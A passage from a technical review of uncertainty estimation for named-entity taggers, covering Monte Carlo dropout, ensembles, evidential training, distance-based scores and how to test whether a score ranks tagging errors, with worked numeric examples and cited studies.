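Monte Carlo dropout lowered tagging performance by about one point, with or without the other change. Xiao and Wang took the label with the highest average probability for each token, and suggest that this may break patterns across tokens that a single pass captures, but they did not test this explanation. Their dropout rate of 0.5 switches off half of the affected units in every pass, which could also have lowered performance. They report one figure per tagger with no spread over training runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. The result concerns averaged labels, so an operator who keeps the ordinary output from step 1 and uses the extra passes only for scoring loses no accuracy.

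Decoding each pass separately preserves the label patterns but discards the probabilities, so a pass that gives an entity a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99. A third option is to average first and then search for the best legal labelling. This rules out the sequence O I but can still produce a labelling that was not the best in any pass. For a tagger with a CRF, it is better to compute the entity's exact probability in each pass with the constrained forward algorithm and then average those probabilities. This method accounts for the dependencies between labels and keeps the probabilities.

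### Matching entities across passes

*TURNER* (Geng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) labels Chinese text character by character and decodes each dropout pass. It compares the entities from eight passes with those in the ordinary output, treats any entity that appears in one but not the other as uncertain, and merges uncertain entities that overlap or are adjacent.

In one example, the text contains the name "Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation", and the ordinary output marks only "Asia-Pacific", as a place. Of four alternative labellings, one agrees, one marks the whole name as an organisation, and two keep the place but mark a separate organisation later in the name. Merging the disagreements gives one uncertain span that covers the full name, which is a sensible unit to look up or show to a reviewer.

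On four datasets, 51% to 70% of the labels inside the uncertain stretches were correct, compared with at least 98% outside them. Disagreement located difficult text well, but it missed many errors. On Weibo posts, the tagger's F1 was 70.1, and correcting every label in the uncertain stretches would have raised it only to 81.2. The remaining 19 points were lost to errors in text where all eight passes matched the ordinary output.

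Geng and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, replacing the dropout passes with the highest-scoring labellings from a single pass. It finds close alternatives, but it relies on one set of probabilities, so any overconfidence in them carries over.

Each entity can be scored by the share of passes that contain it. The score depends on what counts as a match. Suppose five of eight passes mark "New York City" as a place, two mark only "New York" and one marks nothing. Exact matching gives a score of 5/8, or 0.63, while accepting any overlapping place gives 7/8, or 0.88, so much of the doubt is about the boundary. Extra passes can also reveal missed entities. If the ordinary output leaves "Sarah" unmarked but three of eight passes mark it as a person, the name is a possible omission with a score of 0.38.

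### Ambiguity and disagreement

With several distributions for the same token, an operator can measure how uncertain each pass is and how much the passes differ. Let pₜ be the distribution from pass t, p̄ the average over all T passes, and H the entropy. Then:

- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), measures total uncertainty.
- Mean per-pass entropy, (1/T) Σ H(pₜ), estimates data uncertainty.
- Mutual information, H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(pₜ), estimates model uncertainty.

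Mutual information is also called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is zero when all passes give the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge.

Suppose "Paris" can only be a person or a place, and the probability of a person averages 0.5 across passes. Every pass might give 0.5, or half might give 0.95 and the other half 0.05. In the second case, each pass has an entropy of −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.20 nats.

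| | Every pass 0.5 | Half 0.95, half 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mean per-pass entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.49 |

In the first case, every version of the network spreads its probability for the word over several tags. In the second, each version gives nearly all the probability to one tag, but the versions differ on which tag that is.

The distinction matters less for catching errors. If the average probabilities are accurate, either label for "Paris" has a 50% chance of being wrong in both cases. Ranking by mutual information would put the ambiguous case at the bottom of a reviewer's list, while ranking by predictive entropy would place the two equally. A medical imaging experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) fits this reasoning. With Monte Carlo dropout, entropy was better than mutual information for choosing which retinal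 images to withhold, because it also captured data uncertainty. Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to annotate next or diagnosing why a tagger is unsure.

Mutual information may be small in practice. Ulmer and colleagues inspected the uncertainty of individual sequences and found that the total seemed to consist mostly of data uncertainty. Mutual information is then a small difference between two large entropies, which is hard to estimate from a few passes. With T passes, the observed variance of a probability is on average only (T − 1)/T of its true value, and mutual information has a similar downward bias. Scores from five passes and 20 passes are therefore not directly comparable.

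The variance of each label's probability over the passes also measures disagreement. For "Paris" it is 0 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Training for Low-Resource Neural Sequence Labeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses token-level dropout scores to select reliable tokens in unlabelled text, whose predicted labels then serve as training data.

Xiao and Wang's predicted variance is an alternative estimate of data uncertainty. It was higher for words whose labels varied more in the training data. For example, "Hong" had four different entity labels in that data, while "defended" was always labelled O.

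The names of these scores are unreliable, so comparing studies requires checking the formulas. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe BALD as a measure of total uncertainty, but their formula is the mutual information above, which measures only model uncertainty. They also describe one minus the highest average probability as a measure of model uncertainty that ignores ambiguity, but that score is 0.5 for "Paris" in both cases, so it includes ambiguity. A score labelled only "MC dropout" could be any of these quantities.

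### The Bayesian argument for dropout

The claim that disagreement between dropout passes estimates model uncertainty rests on an argument from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights w of a network as unknown quantities. A prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before training. The data D turn it into a posterior distribution, p(w | D). The ideal prediction for an input x averages over every possible setting of the weights:

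p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout approximates it:

1. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q. To draw from q, take one fixed set of weights and set the weights attached to randomly chosen units to zero.
2. Choose the fixed weights that bring q as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
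3. Minimising that divergence means minimising the expected training loss under q plus a penalty for departing from the prior. Estimating the expected loss with one random mask per example gives ordinary dropout training. The penalty is approximately weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.
4. A network trained with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted q. Averaging T random passes approximates the integral.

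Strictly, this argument is about the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model that Gal and Ghahramani relate to the network.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the form of q. In their example, a small model with ten weights, switching weights on and off gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. None matched the true model, so q gave the truth a probability of zero. The positions of these settings follow from the mechanics of dropout and reflect little of what the data leave uncertain. The user also chooses the dropout rate, often for accuracy, and a rate of zero removes all disagreement between predictions. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original one.

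The objection about zero probability matters less in practice than it sounds. An ensemble of five networks also considers only five settings of the weights, none likely to be the true one, and it can still give useful scores. The objection about the dropout rate is more serious for anyone who wants to interpret the size of the score.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of dropout outputs unchanged, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow because it treats the copies as more evidence. The example is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that with a fixed dropout rate, the distribution of outputs does not respond to the amount of data. One response is to learn the rate during training, and Labach and colleagues describe methods for doing this.

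Step 2 also has a technical flaw. According to *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), the KL divergence is undefined here because q concentrates its probability on a thin part of the space over which the posterior is spread. The same paper shows that a modified divergence makes Gal and Ghahramani's workaround rigorous, so the mathematical argument holds with that change.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty rises away from the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The uncertainty from two standard Bayesian methods rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while Monte Carlo dropout's stayed nearly the same everywhere. Gal and Ghahramani had earlier obtained a better result with atmospheric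 carbon dioxide readings. Their dropout predictions far from the data were poor, but the uncertainty there was high. Their networks were much larger, with four or five layers of 1,024 units against two layers of 32, which may be part of the reason. Neither experiment involved text, and Djupskås and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone rejects the method.

It is sensible to treat dropout disagreement in a tagger as a heuristic and test it on labelled text. It can rank outputs usefully even if the Bayesian interpretation is wrong. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), mutual information from dropout fell within a fairly narrow range, which might be good enough for comparing inputs but was less suitable where the absolute values mattered.

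### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several copies of a tagger, each trained separately from its own random starting point. The operator runs every copy on the text and uses the same formulas as before, with copies in place of dropout passes. Using five copies is common. Vazhentsev and colleagues train each copy on a different random 90% of the data.

The networks in an ensemble can differ more than dropout passes do. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and separate training runs can end in different ones, whereas dropout passes are all reduced versions of a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, attribute the strength of ensembles to this variety and rate them as the gold standard among uncertainty methods. In the Djupskås experiment, combining dropout networks from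 different random starts also produced the missing rise in uncertainty inside the gap. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' entity tagging tests, ensembles ranked errors better than dropout did.

Averaging the predictions of several copies of a model can also improve the labels. Ulmer and colleagues found that ensembles of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, performed about as well as fine-tuned BERT models and sometimes better.

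Ensembles of taggers built on a pretrained language model may be less varied, because the copies usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Training each copy on a different sample of the data adds some variety, and starting from different pretrained models would add more.

The copies can agree and still be wrong, because they are trained on the same annotations. If every "ER" in the training notes is a biomarker, all five copies may confidently tag "ER" as a biomarker even where it means emergency room.

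Gillis and Trappenberg also describe cheaper approximations:

- Snapshot ensembles save several versions of the network during one training run, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.
- BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to a shared set of weights.
- SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through late in training, then draws new versions from it.
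- Masksembles uses a fixed set of dropout masks, which places it between dropout and a full ensemble.

These methods reduce the cost of training or storage, but they generally still need a prediction from each member.

### Varying only the last layer

Most of a tagger's computation goes into turning tokens into vectors. If the random variation is confined to the last layer, the tagger can compute the vectors once and rerun just that layer.

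Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that ordinary dropout in the last layer adds little, so they choose the dropout masks with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets that favours dissimilar items. Each mask keeps units whose outputs are not strongly correlated. They select a varied subset from a pool of 100 masks, judging variety either by which units the masks keep or by how much their predictions differ on text from another source. The masks usually keep fewer than half the units, which distorts the probabilities, so each mask needs its own calibration on held-out data. The method adds less than 0.5% of the computation that full Monte Carlo dropout adds. On entity tagging, it came close to full dropout when scoring sentences but did not match it.

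Another option is the last-layer Laplace approximation, which Gillis and Trappenberg include in their survey. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights of the last layer, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss rises as those weights change. An operator can add it to a trained tagger without retraining. A further option is to train several output layers on top of one shared network and compare their predictions.

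Like single-pass scores, last-layer methods cannot separate the two senses of "ER" if the network below the last layer gives both nearly the same vector. Full dropout and full ensembles also vary the vectors, so they might separate the two senses.

### Sampling from generative taggers

A language model that writes out entities as a list can produce a different list each time, because it can sample each token from a probability distribution. An operator can request ten lists, match the entities across them, and use the share of lists that contain each entity as its confidence. If six of the ten lists contain "Paris" as a person, the confidence is 0.6. The method works even with a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

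The comparison should be between sets of entities rather than strings, since two lists of the same entities in a different order are equivalent. If a name is repeated in a document, such as "Paris" once as a person and once as a place, the model also has to give positions or surrounding text so that the lists can be matched.

The shares also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.94, and at 2 it falls to 0.67. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the lists would normally be identical and the method would give every entity a confidence of 1.

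Repeated sampling resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but it draws every list from the same weights. Disagreement among the lists therefore reflects the spread of a single distribution, much as single-pass entropy does, and does not estimate mutual information between the output and the weights. If the model gives a wrong entity a probability of 0.999, there is a 99% chance that all ten lists will contain it.

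Estimating model uncertainty requires several models. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales) develops an ensemble framework for models that generate sequences, with measures for single tokens and complete outputs, and tests it on translation and speech recognition. Applying this framework to a generative tagger is harder than using an ensemble of CRFs. Each generated token depends on all the earlier ones, so the operator cannot efficiently add up the probabilities of every list that contains a given entity and has to estimate the total by sampling.

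### Comparing the costs

The table uses 20 passes for dropout, five copies for an ensemble and ten samples for a generative tagger.

| Method | Networks to train and store | Computation per text |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 1 pass |
| Last-layer dropout | 1 | Slightly more than 1 pass |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 passes |
| Full Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 passes, plus 1 for the ordinary output |
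| Repeated sampling | 1 | 10 generated lists |

Dropout is the easiest method to try because it needs no new training. But with these settings, an ensemble uses about a quarter as much computation per text as dropout, so it can use less overall once the tagger has processed enough documents to offset the training of four more copies. Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout passes can run at the same time, which keeps the waiting time close to that of a single pass. The total computation stays the same, and the hardware must be able to handle the passes together.

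Dropout takes less storage than an ensemble because it needs only one model. One of the taggers that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested has 110 million parameters, so an ensemble of five would have 550 million. A server can easily hold that many, but a phone may not be able to.

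## Scores from evidential training and from distance to the training data

Dropout and ensembles estimate model uncertainty by comparing several predictions. Two other groups of methods are meant to provide similar information from a single pass. An evidential tagger outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and a low total is supposed to mean that little of the training data was relevant to the token. Distance scores measure how far a token's internal vector is from vectors from the training data, on the assumption that a tagger makes more mistakes on words unlike those it was trained on.

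### Evidence for each label

An evidential tagger replaces softmax with a function that turns each logit into a non-negative number, the evidence eₖ for label k. Adding one unit to each gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. These numbers set a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. It does the job of a collection of dropout outputs without the repeated passes. With K labels:

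- Total: S = Σ αₖ, the total evidence plus K
- Probability of label k: αₖ / S
- Uncertainty, also called vacuity: K / S

Suppose the labels for "Paris" are person, place, organisation and O, so K = 4.

| Evidence | Vacuity | Top probability | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/4 = 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 36 for person | 4/40 = 0.1 | 37/40 = 0.925 | 0 |
| 18 for person, 18 for place | 4/40 = 0.1 | 19/40 = 0.475 | 0.9 |

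Splitting the 36 units evenly between person and place leaves the vacuity at 0.1, even though the two labels are now equally likely. Vacuity measures a lack of evidence, not ambiguity between labels. The top probability, in contrast, does not show how much evidence there is. It is 0.25 both with no evidence and with 100 units for each of the four labels, whereas vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

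Dissonance measures conflict between labels. *Uncertainty Estimation on Sequential Labeling via Uncertainty Transmission* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2023) computes it from the belief in each label, bₖ = eₖ / S. Dissonance is high when the beliefs in two or more labels are large and similar. In the split case, both beliefs are 0.45, so dissonance is 0.9.

If exp(zᵢ) is used as the evidence, vacuity is the same score that Ulmer and colleagues compute from an ordinary tagger's logits. The software library *probly* (2026) uses exp(zᵢ) this way in its evidential models. These models differ from an ordinary tagger in their training, which is meant to make the total evidence meaningful.

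### Training a tagger to output evidence

The usual loss is the average cross-entropy over all the label probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution allows. For whole numbers it reduces to a short sum, 1/α + 1/(α + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1), where α belongs to the correct label. If "Paris" is a person, the loss is:

- 0.08 with 36 units for person (1/37 + 1/38 + 1/39)
- 1.83 with no evidence (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)
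- 4.25 with 36 units for place

Evidence for a wrong label gives a higher loss than no evidence, so training tends to produce low total evidence on tokens that the network often gets wrong. A penalty strengthens this effect. One common version pushes the evidence for every label except the correct one towards zero.

*E-NER* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies evidential training to entity tagging and makes two changes to the loss. One is meant to stop O tokens from dominating training, as they ordinarily do because they far outnumber entity tokens. It multiplies each token's classification loss by one minus the belief in its correct label. A token with 36 of 40 units on the correct label has a weight of 0.1, and a token with no evidence has a weight of 1.

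The other change adds a penalty of −ln u to the loss for each training token the tagger mislabels, where u is the vacuity. The penalty is 2.30 at a vacuity of 0.1 and 0 at a vacuity of 1. Its weight starts small and grows during training, so the network learns the labels first.

The method uses training tokens that the model labels wrongly as a substitute for unfamiliar text, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ. Many tokens that the model mislabels throughout training are probably ambiguous or misannotated. Raising their vacuity may help to catch errors, but it makes missing evidence harder to distinguish from ambiguity.

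The tests covered three kinds of tagger and measured whether uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar entities than for familiar ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar entity scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. For entities from another domain the results were:

| Tagger | Ordinary | Plain evidential | E-NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels (BERT) | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.799 |
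| Spans | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.824 |
| Generated entities | 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.847 |

Plain evidential training made little difference, so most of the gain came from the changes to the loss. For entities with typing errors, E-NER improved on the ordinary taggers by less than one point. E-NER did not harm tagging. On OntoNotes, a large mixed collection, it raised the token tagger's F1 from 88.2 to 88.7 and reduced the average gap between the tagger's confidence and its accuracy from 0.105 to 0.060.

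Zhang and colleagues also removed each change in turn from the span tagger. Removing the extra term for wrong tokens increased the confidence gap on CoNLL-2003 from 0.041 to 0.058. Removing the weighting lowered F1 on OntoNotes by 0.7 points and barely changed the gap.

Another experiment used uncertainty to choose 5.5% of the CoNLL-2003 training data. A tagger trained on E-NER's selection reached an F1 of 90.9, compared with 88.7 for Monte Carlo dropout's selection and 85.4 for a random one. Plain evidential training reached 90.5, so E-NER's special loss mattered less here. The detection tests show that E-NER responds to unfamiliar entities, but they don't show that it finds errors. Even so, LinkNER later used E-NER's scores to decide which entities to send to a language model.

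### Passing evidence between tokens

The Sequential Labeling Posterior Network (SLPN) of He and colleagues gets its evidence from an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around a token. It works in four steps:

1. A small network compresses the token's vector to fewer dimensions.
2. A density model estimates how common such a vector is among training tokens of each label.
3. The evidence for a label is that density, times the number of training examples, times how often the word itself had that label. If "Apple" was an organisation 200 times and a food 800 times, the last factor is 0.2 or 0.8.
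4. An attention layer computes further evidence from all the tokens in the text and adds it to the token's own.

Step 4 is based on the idea that a token should get a higher uncertainty score if its sentence is uncertain. In He and colleagues' example, two tokens each have an uncertainty of 0.4 on their own, but one is in a more uncertain sentence and should end up with a higher score. The formula can only partly achieve this. The added evidence is always positive, so other tokens can only lower a token's vacuity, and an uncertain sentence can at most lower it by less.

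In tests on one dataset of restaurant queries and two about films, He and colleagues left the rarest entity types out of training, then checked whether uncertainty was higher for entities of those types. They tested wrong spans separately, because a span such as "Obama was" has no correct type and cannot be classed as familiar or unfamiliar. In this test, a good score ranks wrong spans as more uncertain than the entities in the reference annotations.

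The table gives the AUROC of each method's best score out of up to five:

| Method | Unseen types: restaurants | Simple films | Complex films | Wrong spans: restaurants | Simple films | Complex films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Posterior Network | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| E-NER | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
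| SLPN | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Dropout was the worst method for unseen types and the best for wrong spans on all three datasets. On restaurant queries, SLPN's vacuity had an AUROC of only 0.51 for wrong spans, while a score based on its top probability reached 0.66. This fits the "Paris" example, since a tagger can have plenty of evidence about a phrase and still be unsure where the name ends.

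The comparison is imperfect because each method made its own predictions, so the entities to rank differed. On the simple film dataset, E-NER produced 923 wrong spans and dropout 488, and E-NER's F1 was 13 points lower. Choosing the best score after seeing the test results also inflates every method's results. The Posterior Network beat dropout at finding wrong spans on both film datasets when measured instead by the area under the precision-recall curve.

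SLPN's headline result is a gain of 5.54 points over the Posterior Network on restaurant queries. It uses that precision-recall measure and covers only unseen types. When wrong spans were included, SLPN led dropout by 2.01 points. Someone mainly concerned with boundary errors would have had little reason to prefer SLPN.

### Does vacuity measure what the model lacks?

Model uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several common evidential losses instead push the total evidence towards a fixed target of 1/λ, where λ is the penalty strength that the developer chose. This target does not change with the amount of training text. With four labels, a λ of 0.1 gives 10 units of evidence and a vacuity of 4/14 = 0.29, while a λ of 0.01 gives 100 units and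 a vacuity of 0.04.

The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training, but experiments on images showed the same pattern. As Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the evidential estimate of model uncertainty stayed almost constant.

The result does not apply directly to E-NER, whose penalty ignores evidence for the correct label. But the loss on correctly labelled tokens then keeps falling as their evidence grows, so their total evidence depends partly on when training stops. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in small networks trained without a penalty, where the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

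Jürgens and colleagues also compared evidential uncertainty with a direct measurement, which they made by training an ordinary network on 100 resampled training sets and recording how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty ranges clearly differed from the measured ones, especially where there were no training data. They argue that the penalty sets the total amount of uncertainty for the whole training set. One token can then have a higher score than another, but the size of a score means nothing on its own.

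*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential training to clicks on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism of evidential methods but treats the score as a useful heuristic. That is reasonable for ranking, which needs only relative values. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) argues instead that the prior and the penalty are meant to produce high uncertainty away from the training data. But the loss is computed only on training examples, so unless those include unfamiliar inputs, the network may not produce high uncertainty on them.

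Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) accept the criticism and change the method in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They train a classifier and a density model separately, then multiply the classifier's probabilities by the estimated number of nearby training examples. If there are about 36 training tokens near "Paris" and the classifier is evenly split between person and place, each gets 18 units. More data of the same kind would raise the total and lower the vacuity. The density model is the weak point, since Shen and colleagues found that density-based evidential methods may do badly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

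Shen and colleagues favour a return to multiple models. They trained several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the classifiers' predictions. On images, this improved detection of both errors and unfamiliar inputs. The final network needs only one pass per input, but training takes more computation than for an ensemble because the evidential network must be trained as well as the classifiers.

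Evidential training may have little advantage over ordinary softmax training for withholding doubtful outputs. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of a simplified evidential one. On a dataset of spoken commands, the simplified versions, including softmax, were about as good as the original evidential method at choosing which predictions to withhold.

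### Mahalanobis distance

A token can be far from all the training data and still get a softmax probability of 0.99. Mahalanobis distance measures how far away it is, taking into account how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. For a token with vector h, the score is

d(h) = min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average vector of training tokens with label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. Strictly, this is the squared distance.

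Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the person tokens centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A token at (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, while a token at (0, 2) scores 2²/1 = 4. Both are two units from the centre, but the second is more unusual because person tokens vary less in that direction.

To add the score to a trained tagger, an operator runs the training text through it once, saves the vectors, and computes their averages and covariance. The operator can then delete the vectors. If each vector has 768 numbers, as in BERT-base, the covariance matrix has about 590,000 entries and takes up 2.4 megabytes. Vazhentsev and colleagues score a sentence by its most distant token.

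Like vacuity, distance can miss tokens whose label is ambiguous. If the training data contain "Paris" as a person and as a place in similar sentences, a new "Paris" may be very close to both groups. The O label covers everything from verbs to commas, so a single average probably describes it badly. If the network gives both senses of "ER" the same vector, their distances are also identical.

A large distance sometimes reflects only that the text is unusual in general. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a broad background collection, such as web text (*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that operate computer screens, this correction raised AUROC for every combination of model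 and dataset, in one case from 0.39 to 0.86.

Another remedy is to combine distance with probability. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) builds hybrid scores by converting each score to a rank before merging them, since a distance of 40 and a probability of 0.6 are not on the same scale. A tagger could then flag "Paris" because its most likely labels have similar probabilities, and an unknown drug name because it is far from the training data.

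Results for distance alone vary widely. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that it ranked errors better than softmax on three text classification tasks, including judging whether sentences are grammatical. *ALIEN* (2025) reports the opposite on the same grammar task, with an AUROC of 0.62 for distance and 0.77 for entropy. *ALIEN*'s proposed method adjusts the model's entropy with an added output layer. It is one of the few recent methods tested on token labelling, where it reached 0.90 on CoNLL-2003 and 0.91 on WNUT-2017, a noisier dataset, and had the best average rank of the methods compared.

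### Nearest neighbours and Gaussian processes

A nearest-neighbour score keeps the training vectors and measures the distance from a new token to the closest few, say ten. It suits the O label because it does not assume that each label forms one cluster. The neighbours' labels can also show that the text is ambiguous even when the distances are small, as when four of the ten nearest tokens to "Paris" are places and six are people. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) includes a related method that estimates density by adding up contributions from training examples, with nearer ones counting for more.

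The drawback is having to store a vector for every training token and search those vectors for each new token. At 768 numbers per vector, 200,000 training tokens take up about 600 megabytes. Vectors from private documents may also be sensitive.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With one training point, no noise and a standard similarity function, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at 2. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so one pass gives both a prediction and a variance.

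This works only if different inputs stay apart inside the network. SNGP therefore divides weight matrices by their largest stretching factor at each training step, a technique called spectral normalisation. This provably keeps distances meaningful in some image networks. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not generally hold for Transformers, and in theirs they normalised only one matrix near the output. In their tests, SNGP helped on two text classification tasks but ranked errors on CoNLL-2003 far worse than softmax did. Their combination of spectral normalisation and Mahalanobis distance gave the best text classification results among the methods that add little computation.

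### Retraining or stored vectors

| Method | Change to training | Extra data to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evidential tagger, E-NER | New output function and loss | None |
| SLPN | New loss, density model and attention layer | The added layers |
| Evidence from a separate density model | Train the density model only | The density model |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Averages and covariance |
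| Nearest neighbours | None | All training vectors |
| Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation | Retrain with normalised weights | Averages and covariance |
| SNGP | Retrain with a new last layer | The layer's covariance |

*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) describes a way to avoid the limitation in the first row by converting already trained models into evidential ones. Distance scores need no retraining, but they require access to the tagger's internal vectors, which commercial services often withhold. Any further training of the tagger changes these vectors, so the operator has to run the training text through the new version and recompute the averages or neighbours.

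## Testing how well a score ranks errors

A ranking test sorts a tagger's outputs by uncertainty score and checks whether the wrong ones come near the uncertain end. Because it uses only the order, it can compare any of the scores described so far, whatever their scales. It requires some text that people have labelled.

### Setting up the test

1. Set aside labelled documents that nobody has used to train the tagger, fit the score or choose between scores.
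2. Run the tagger and make a table with one row per unit (token, entity or sentence). Each row holds the document's name, the uncertainty score and whether the output was right.
3. Sort the rows by score and compute the measures described below.
4. Draw documents at random with replacement until there are as many as before, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Recompute the measures, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.
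5. To compare two scores, compute both on every resample and record the difference.

Step 4 draws whole documents because errors cluster within them. If an article mentions Ajax ten times and the tagger marks it as a place each time, the ten wrong rows add little more information than one would. Resampling single rows would treat them as ten independent errors and make the interval too narrow. The same problem arises when one patient has several records, so *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) resamples patients.

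*IntLawNER* (2026), a test of taggers on international law, computes intervals by resampling 434 documents 1,000 times. Two rare entity types have only 37 and 18 examples in the test text, and their F1 intervals span 30 to 40 points, too wide for any useful comparison. In a ranking test, the interval's width usually depends most on the number of errors. If a score catches 60 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%, even if the errors are independent. If it catches 12 of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 81%.

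Retraining the tagger can change the result, and resampling documents does not measure that change. *IntLawNER* measures it separately by training each model from five random starting points. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.011 for one model and 0.002 for another. The document interval is enough for an operator with one fixed tagger, but a claim about a method in general also requires a measure of variation across training runs.

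Outputs should also be judged right or wrong independently of the score. Otherwise, a score trained on automatically produced labels could do well by reproducing their mistakes. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores stretches of text written by language models, trains its score on such labels but tests it against human annotations.

### AUROC

Suppose a tagger marks 1,000 entities, of which 100 are wrong. An operator flags the 200 with the highest uncertainty scores and finds 60 of the errors among them. The remaining 800 contain 40 errors, so their error rate is 5%. Flagging 200 entities at random would have caught about 20 errors and left the rate at 10%.

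This result describes a single cut-off, while AUROC covers all of them. To compute it for error ranking, compare every wrong entity with every right one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong one scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

The 100 wrong and 900 right entities form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. In 60 × 760 = 45,600 of them, only the wrong entity is flagged, so the score ranks the pair correctly. In 40 × 140 = 5,600, only the right entity is flagged, so the ranking is incorrect. In the other 38,800, both entities are flagged or neither is, so the cut-off doesn't show how the score ranks them. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.94.

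If the score had only two values, flagged and unflagged, those 38,800 pairs would be ties and the AUROC would be 0.72. Some formulas treat ties differently. The one in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts only pairs in which the wrong output scores strictly higher, which would give 0.51 for the same flags. The choice of formula matters for scores with few possible values, such as the share of eight dropout passes that contain an entity.

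Comparing average confidence on correct and incorrect outputs is a weaker test than AUROC. *DeformAr* (2025) finds that, for most labels, an Arabic and an English entity tagger were both more confident on average when they were right. Yet both made many errors with high confidence, and the English tagger often confused organisations with places. An average can hide such errors, whereas AUROC falls with every correct output that scores as more uncertain than an error.

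### Precision and recall

In the example, 60 of the 200 flagged entities are wrong, so the flags have a precision of 30%. There are 100 errors in total, so recall is 60%. Plotting precision against recall at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the score ranks errors. A random order gives an area roughly equal to the error rate, here 0.10.

In these figures, errors are the positive class. Some software makes correct outputs the positive class instead, and a random order then scores about 0.90 on the same table. A reported area means little unless the reader also knows the positive class and the error rate.

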